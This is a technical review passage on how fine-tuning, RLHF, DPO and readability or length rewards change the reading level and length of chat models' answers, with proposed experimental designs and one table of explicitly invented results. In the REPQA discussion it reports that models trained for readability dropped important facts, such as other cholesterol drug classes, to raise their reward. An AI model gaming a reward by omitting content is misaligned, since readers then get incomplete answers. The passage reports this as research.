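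None of these studies reports average reading grades for a general-purpose chat model immediately before and after reinforcement learning on human comparisons. Claims that RLHF makes such models' writing easier or harder to read still lack that measurement.

### Other explanations

SFT is the most important alternative explanation. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) used Flesch Reading Ease as its main measure of success in making a model sound natural in conversation. Fine-tuning on example answers and writing a system prompt both changed the score, and fine-tuning worked better. Developers can therefore change a model's reading level considerably without collecting any preference comparisons.

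SFT can also account for most of the change between a base model and a finished one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 recalled information from the prompt at different stages of training. The base model failed 194 times out of 400, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the improvement came with SFT, though readability may follow a different pattern. The paper notes that even comparisons between neighbouring stages are observational, because they don't isolate one training objective. Each stage may also bring new prompts and data.

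The tuned style seems to be shared across companies. *Do LLMs write like humans?* trained classifiers to distinguish human writing from a single model's writing, then tested them on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5. Classifiers trained on the tuned models' writing did better than chance, but those trained on base Llama's did not. GPT-3.5 therefore probably has some of the same noun-heavy style, which tends to raise readability grades. But the researchers acknowledge that differences between the tuned models could come from either raters' preferences or the choice of tuning tasks, and that companies disclose too little to tell.

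Pretraining text can also affect readability. A model pretrained mostly on encyclopedias may write differently by default from one pretrained mostly on forums. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) pretrained models on either human-written text or a simplified version of it, and used Flesch Reading Ease to check that the simplified version was easier to read. If researchers then gave both models identical further training, the same design could show how much of a chat model's reading level comes from pretraining.

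The user's prompt is easier to overlook because it isn't part of the model. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) asked models to answer research questions for audiences with different levels of expertise. Between one pair of adjacent levels, GPT-5.1 used more jargon for the more expert audience on 93% of the questions and wrote a longer answer on all of them. Flesch scores did not change consistently, so a prompt can make an answer more technical without a corresponding change in its score. Two studies of the same model may therefore disagree if their prompts describe the reader differently.

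Model size seems less important for style, judging by the small differences between the two sizes of Llama 3. It could still have an indirect effect, since a larger model stores more information and may put more technical detail into an answer.

### Comparing OpenAI's models

All these explanations apply to comparisons of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. It helps to write a chat model's average reading grade as a sum:

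final grade = base model's grade + change from SFT + change from RLHF

The difference between two chat models combines the differences in all three terms. If RLHF had made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two grades harder to read, comparing them would not reveal that effect. A gap of two grades could also come from pretraining alone. *Vernacular?* (2024) found GPT-4 and GPT-4o better than GPT-3.5 at writing for a requested reading level, but GPT-3.5 also had RLHF, so this result does not show that RLHF caused the improvement.

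Among OpenAI's models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are the closest to a before-and-after pair. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on text-davinci-002 and trained it with PPO, so the two share a base model and much of their later training. If text-davinci-003 answered the same prompts with text two grade levels harder to read, that would be a reasonable hint that PPO contributed to the difference.

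The comparison has three problems. The two models may have had different training data, which could shift the reading level in either direction. Text-davinci-002 had learned to imitate labelers' top-rated answers, so their tastes had already influenced it, which would probably make the effect of PPO look smaller than it was. Neither model is still available, so researchers need stored answers to identical prompts, generated with the same temperature and length limit, and can't generate more to check a surprising result.

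A small difference between the two models would therefore be hard to interpret, and a large one would at most suggest that RLHF caused it. Stored answers from their base model, code-davinci-002, would be a useful third point of comparison, but a base model needs worked examples in the prompt to answer questions reliably.

### A test with open models

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by comparing three versions of one open model: the base model, the SFT model and the model after preference tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists several suitable families. For OLMo 2, the base model is OLMo-2-1124-7B, and the SFT and preference-tuned versions add "-SFT" and "-DPO" to that name. The version ending in "-Instruct" was also trained with reinforcement learning using checkable rewards, so it belongs in a separate comparison.

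OLMo 2 can only partly substitute for a model trained with RLHF as OpenAI practised it, because its preference tuning used DPO on synthetic preferences, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The AlpacaFarm models were trained with PPO, but language models imitated the human judges. To test RLHF, a team would need to start with an SFT model, collect human comparisons and run PPO.

A team that does its own training should add a control by training a second reward model on the same comparisons, with the winner of each pair chosen at random, and then running PPO with the same settings. If both models' text becomes equally hard to read, the labelers' preferences are not the cause. Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds, because optimisation can amplify a chance imbalance in one reward model into a change of one reading grade level or more.

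All versions should answer the same prompts, without a system prompt and at the same temperature. Qiu and colleagues removed requests for a particular style or format from their prompts, which makes sense for testing the default reading level. They gave the base models three worked examples because these models tend to be unstable when answering questions directly. When the examples had no formatting, they still had to discard 24% of the OLMo 3 base model's answers as off-topic, incomplete or otherwise unusable, compared with less than 4% for most tuned models. The examples can also set the base model's reading level, so it is worth repeating the test with easier and harder examples, and treating the SFT and preference-tuned models as the main comparison.

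Three hundred prompts with ten answers each should be enough. If answers to the same prompt vary by about one grade, and the true effect also varies by about one grade between prompts, the average difference between any two models would have a margin of error of roughly 0.12 grades.

The next step is to score the cleaned answers and report the two components separately. With these invented results, the grade alone would be misleading:

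| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 17 | 1.50 | 8.7 |
| SFT | 16 | 1.60 | 9.5 |
| RLHF | 14 | 1.70 | 9.9 |

The RLHF model's text scores 1.2 grades harder to read than the base model's, but about two thirds of that increase came from SFT. RLHF added 0.4 grades, because longer words raised the score by 1.2 grades and shorter sentences lowered it by 0.8.

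Answers of different lengths often contain different things, such as extra warnings or examples. To allow for this, the researcher can repeat the analysis on pairs of SFT and RLHF answers to the same prompt whose word counts are within 10% of each other. The full set of answers shows the total effect of RLHF, including any effect of writing more, and the matched pairs show roughly what remains at equal length. The matched pairs may be unusual, since they will tend to include the SFT model's longest answers and the RLHF model's shortest, so the researcher should report how many prompts had no match.

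The last part is a comprehension test. The researcher randomly assigns each participant one version of an answer and asks questions about points that both versions contain. Otherwise, a version could do better because it includes more facts. If people normally get about 70% of the questions right, detecting a difference of five percentage points takes around 1,300 responses for each version, and more if each participant answers several questions. The researcher should also record reading time.

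To separate the effects of formatting and wording, a study should show half the participants each answer with its headings and lists, and the other half the same words as plain paragraphs. If the RLHF answers have higher grade levels on a readability formula, but people understand them better only when the lists are visible, then RLHF has made the wording harder by the formula and the layout easier to use. A paper that reported only the grade level would conclude that RLHF made the answers less readable.

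## Changing length, style and reading level

If answers became longer or harder to read during training, the best remedy depends on which stage caused the change. If SFT made the model use longer words, correcting the reward model doesn't remove the cause, so plainer demonstrations are a more direct fix. If preference tuning caused the change, a team can alter the comparisons, the reward or the objective, but then has to retrain the chat model. People who only use a finished model can change the prompt, which is easier but less reliable.

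### New comparisons

The obvious first step is to tell labelers what to prefer. In *ODIN*, a study of length bias, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave human judges four criteria: fit with the user's intent, clarity and precision, directness and relevance, and efficiency and brevity. A team could give its labelers similar criteria, but old comparisons would still reflect the old instructions. Before paying for new comparisons, the team can have labelers judge a few hundred old pairs again under the new criteria and count how many verdicts change.

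A team should judge new instructions to labelers mainly by the answers of a model trained on the resulting comparisons, because it can't tell from the labels alone whether the instructions worked. It takes about 9,600 comparisons to establish that labelers' preference for harder text is within one percentage point of an even split, and training can amplify even a preference that small.

A team can also add artificial comparisons, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did to correct reward models. For each unwanted feature, such as jargon, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had it. GPT-4o rewrote the losing answer to add the feature, and the researchers paired the rewrite with the original winner. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

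After this training, the reward models disagreed with the human majority less often on vagueness (by 22.8 percentage points), jargon (17.1) and length (3.4), but disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. The original models had favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery less than people did, so training them to always score responses with these features lower overcorrected. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so that benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

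A team should therefore first collect human judgements on matched pairs, then correct the reward model only for features where its scores conflict with those judgements. The effect on a chat model is still uncertain, because the researchers did not train one with the corrected reward models.

### Separating length from quality

The easiest way to correct a reward model's scores is to leave the model unchanged and subtract the part of each score that length predicts. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an earlier study in which this raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. Fein and colleagues instead used a probe (a simple classifier) to locate the signal for length inside the reward model, then removed it. This worked both for a model that favoured wordy answers and for newer ones that penalised them too much, without lowering their baseline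 accuracy.

ODIN separates length from quality during the reward model's training. The final layer produces two scores, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Their sum has to predict the labelers' choices through the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and two further terms keep them apart:

- length term = |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)
- overlap term = |w_Q · w_L|

Here corr is the correlation across a batch of answers, and w_Q and w_L are the weights that produce the two scores. The length term is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates perfectly with it. The overlap term discourages the two scores from using the same internal features. Setting all the quality weights to zero would also satisfy both terms, so the method fixes the scale of the weights. Reinforcement learning then uses only r_Q.

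Chen and colleagues trained the reward model ODIN on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on new comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The separation was less complete than these figures suggest. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. When they preferred the shorter one, the ordinary reward model agreed with them 39.3% of the time and ODIN 45.4%, both worse than chance. Together with the results for the other pairs, this implies that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. A likely reason is that the length term measures correlation across answers to different prompts, while labelers compare answers to the same prompt.

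The chat models still improved. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of the starting model, then plotted the scores against average length, so that no model could look better just by writing more. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, models trained with ODIN scored higher than models trained with the ordinary reward model, even when a length penalty and a cap on rewards were added to the ordinary one. Eight students also preferred ODIN's answers when they compared answers of similar average length. A stronger KL penalty also limited length, but it kept the model so close to its starting point that its answers improved less.

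### Rewarding readability

Removing a bias from the reward does not add a reward for plain language. A trainer who wants a particular reading level can add it to the reward, since a program can calculate the grade level of any answer. Two studies did this and reached different conclusions about the drawbacks.

In *REPQA*, Qiu and colleagues trained three open models on 36,060 health questions with this reward:

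reward = −( a × |grade − 6| + b × jargon + c × trivial )

- grade is the answer's Flesch–Kincaid grade.
- jargon is the percentage of its words that appear in a list of 2,058 medical terms.
- trivial is 1 for an answer with no real content and 0 otherwise.
- a, b and c set how much each part counts.

Training used a version of GRPO that assigns more of the reward or penalty to the medical terms. On average, the reading grade fell by 41.4% and the share of medical terms by 73.3%.

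To test whether the answers still contained the important facts, the researchers gave each one to GPT-4o mini with a multiple-choice question meant to be hard to get right without it. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini chose correctly, calculated from the results for each type of question.

| Model | Ordinary answers | Prompted for grade 6 and no jargon | Trained for readability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
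| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6% | 77.7% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.6% | 74.1% | 79.5% |

Training for readability lowered each model's score by about five points compared with ordinary answers. Prompting worked better than training for Llama but worse for Qwen. When prompted, Qwen simplified more than necessary, which probably made it leave out some facts. Its average reading grades were between 3.6 and 5.0 with prompting, compared with 5.1 to 6.3 after training.

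The reward helps explain the loss because it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or complete. When asked about cholesterol drugs, one trained model named only statins and covered the other classes, such as fibrates and niacin, in one vague sentence. Each medical term lowers the reward, so an answer that leaves out a drug can score as high as one that explains it.

Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, found no such drawback. They started with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. They added a second objective that trains the model to imitate answers in the dataset, with more weight on those that are easier to read. The readability reward is 1 at fourth grade or below, 0 at ninth grade or above, and falls steadily in between. With their settings, the easiest answers to a prompt count at most 1.65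 times as much as the hardest.

For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the average grade was 6.98 with the readability reward and 9.23 with KTO alone. GPT-4 chose the more readable model's answers over the dataset's preferred answers 47.1% of the time (±4.4 points), compared with 41.8% (±4.3) for the model trained with KTO alone. The margins overlap, so these results are better evidence that the readability reward didn't greatly reduce quality than that it improved it.

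There are several possible reasons why only Qiu and colleagues found a cost:

- **The test.** GPT-4 chose the better answer overall, and its instructions told it to avoid answers that were "unnecessarily long/complex". That favours simple text directly and may overlook a missing fact. The multiple-choice test looks for the fact.
- **The rest of the objective.** Badrinath and colleagues kept training on people's preferences, which gives the model a reason to stay helpful. The health models had only the readability reward.
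- **The source of the simpler text.** KTO with the readability reward learned from answers already in the dataset. The health models generated their own, so they could discover that omitting things raises the reward.
- **The subject.** Medical answers often depend on exact names, and everyday conversation can do without many of them.

Scoring both kinds of model with both tests would show which of these matters most. Until then, it is safer to assume that a readability reward will lead a model to drop content unless another part of the reward favors keeping it.

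### A before-and-after measurement

Badrinath and colleagues also report reading grades for models with and without preference tuning, which is close to the measurement that research on standard RLHF lacks. These are averages over five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters:

| Training | Average reading grade |
| --- | --- |
| SFT | 7.60 |
| SFT, then offline PPO | 8.14 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.68 |
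| SFT, then KTO | 9.09 |
| SFT, then KTO with readability and safety rewards | 7.46 |

All three ordinary kinds of preference tuning made the text harder to read, by half a grade to one and a half grades. In the training data, the preferred answer was the less readable one 54.1% of the time, so training seems to have amplified another slight preference.

This still does not test RLHF as OpenAI practised it. Offline PPO learns from stored answers rather than generating new ones, and here it used simple good-or-bad rewards instead of a learned reward model. Some of the preferences were Reddit votes. The grades combine several readability formulas. Some of the smaller models rambled after DPO and KTO, but the two LLaMA models did not, and their grades rose too.

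The table also shows that the readability reward produced answers much easier to read than KTO's but only slightly easier than the SFT model's, so it mostly undid the increase in difficulty that KTO had caused. Part of that improvement over KTO may come simply from imitating the dataset, which SFT also does. A run with equal weights for easy and hard answers would have separated the effect of imitation from that of the readability weights. The weights probably did contribute, because across settings a higher weight on readability went with a higher readability reward (a correlation of 0.75).

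### Changing the objective

A trainer who uses DPO has to build the correction into the loss. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from the usual RLHF objective and subtracts α for every token in the answer. Solving for the ideal policy as before gives:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x)] + α|y_w| − α|y_l| )

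|y_w| and |y_l| are the numbers of tokens in the preferred answer and the other one. A longer preferred answer lowers the loss because the extra terms count part of its win as an effect of length, which leaves the model less to learn from that comparison. The model has more to learn when the shorter answer wins.

For example, suppose β is 0.1, α is 0.01, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The last column is one minus the predicted chance, which sets how strongly the next update favours the preferred answer.

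| Preferred answer | Predicted chance that it wins | Strength of the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tokens longer | 65% | 0.35 |
| Same length | 53% | 0.47 |
| 50 tokens shorter | 41% | 0.59 |

Ordinary DPO would use 0.47 in all three cases.

α is therefore the amount of reward deducted per token. At 0.01, a 50-token warning lowers the reward by 0.5, so the ideal policy would make the warning more common only if labelers preferred answers with it more than 62% of the time. The method's main weakness is that the deduction per token is the same for a greeting as for a dosage instruction.

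The correction improved length-controlled scores, though it did not prevent over-optimisation. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how DPO calculates an answer's likelihood, so that length affects it less. It reports better performance with answers 10 to 40% shorter.

If the length penalty is too high, the model leaves out steps and exceptions, and average length won't reveal the omissions. A trainer should therefore test the model on two sets of prompts. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) provides the first, a set of questions best answered briefly, and measures how much text goes beyond what is needed. The second set should contain questions that need long answers, each with a list of points the answer must include.

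### Prompting a finished model

A word limit is easy to request and check, but a reading grade is harder because it depends on the formula used and models often miss it. It may work better to ask for specific features, such as one idea per sentence and an explanation of every technical term.

Chang and colleagues tested several ways of wording such requests. With Llama 3.1 8B, adding specific instructions and dropping the order not to change anything else reduced the median miss from 0.667 to 0.444, where 0 means the text changed by exactly the amount requested. But the rewrites still changed other qualities considerably with every wording.

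Generating several rewrites and keeping the best was more effective. The best of four from this small model came closer to the request than a single attempt by any model tested, including GPT-4.1. But each further doubling of attempts reduced the error only slightly. The method also needs a program that can identify the best rewrite, and readability formulas can't detect missing facts.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the same model to change either reading difficulty or formality without changing the other. They compared a reward for making the requested change with one that also penalised side effects. Lower values are better in both columns.

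| Version | Distance from the requested change | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Rewarded only for the requested change | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Also penalised for side effects | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Rewarding only the requested quality more than doubled the side effects. Penalising side effects as well kept them near their original level. This comparison understates the benefit of the penalty, because the model had returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged before training, and an unchanged text has no side effects. After training with the full reward, the model changed every text.

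Side effects could still be large in individual texts. In one case, the trained model was told to make a news article about a television talent show much more informal without changing anything else. It added fillers such as "totally" and "all like super angry", and the text sounded more casual, but its Flesch–Kincaid grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6. Slightly shorter words lowered the grade by 1.2, while the increase in average sentence length from 23 words to 33 raised it by 3.9.

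Another text shows that the trained model could sometimes avoid this. When asked for more formal but easier writing, the untrained model used words so long that they alone raised the reading level by about seven grades. The trained model also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which slightly more than offset the longer words.

### Settings and policies chosen by the provider

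OpenAI added a verbosity setting to its API with GPT-5 in August 2025. Developers can choose low, medium or high, but an explicit request in the prompt, such as one for five paragraphs, overrides the setting. The setting makes it easy to adjust length but doesn't specify a reading level, and a model may shorten an answer by dropping explanations that a beginner needs. It wasn't available for GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4.

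A provider's written policy can also affect style. In May 2024, OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and said it intended to use the document to guide the researchers and labelers who create RLHF data. A sentence about brevity in the Model Spec could therefore influence which answers labelers prefer, and later what the model writes by default.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and retired much of its detailed style guidance, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That may suit readers better than a fixed rule, since a good length depends on the question. But it leaves outsiders with fewer written standards to check answers against, and a change in the document doesn't show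 that the models' style has changed. Developers who depend on a certain style should state it in their system prompt and test it again after each model update.

### Choosing a remedy

A writer who needs a single plain text should start by listing the facts it must keep. The prompt can then name the reader, set a word limit and include the list. Checking the result against the list matters more than reaching an exact reading grade. Once the facts are right, splitting the remaining long sentences by hand is often quicker than prompting again.

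A developer should put the style request in the system prompt and test it on about a hundred real questions, recording words per answer, words per sentence and the share of required facts included. If the answers are plain but incomplete, the request is probably too strict. If they vary too much, generating four answers to each question and selecting one may help, though generation will cost about four times as much. Fine-tuning on good examples makes sense when the same request has to work across many conversations.

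A trainer should first find out whether people share the reward model's preference. If they don't, corrected comparisons or a separate length score can bring the reward closer to what people want. If they do, changing the result means overruling the labelers, which may be right when the labelers are graduates and the readers are patients. In that case, it is safer to give readability a small weight in the reward than a large one, and to reward correct and complete content as well. The trainer should save copies of the model throughout training and stop when its answers begin to include fewer of the required facts, even if the reading grade is still improving. Because *Reward Bias Substitution* found that correcting one bias can strengthen others, the final check should also cover flattery, confidence and formatting.
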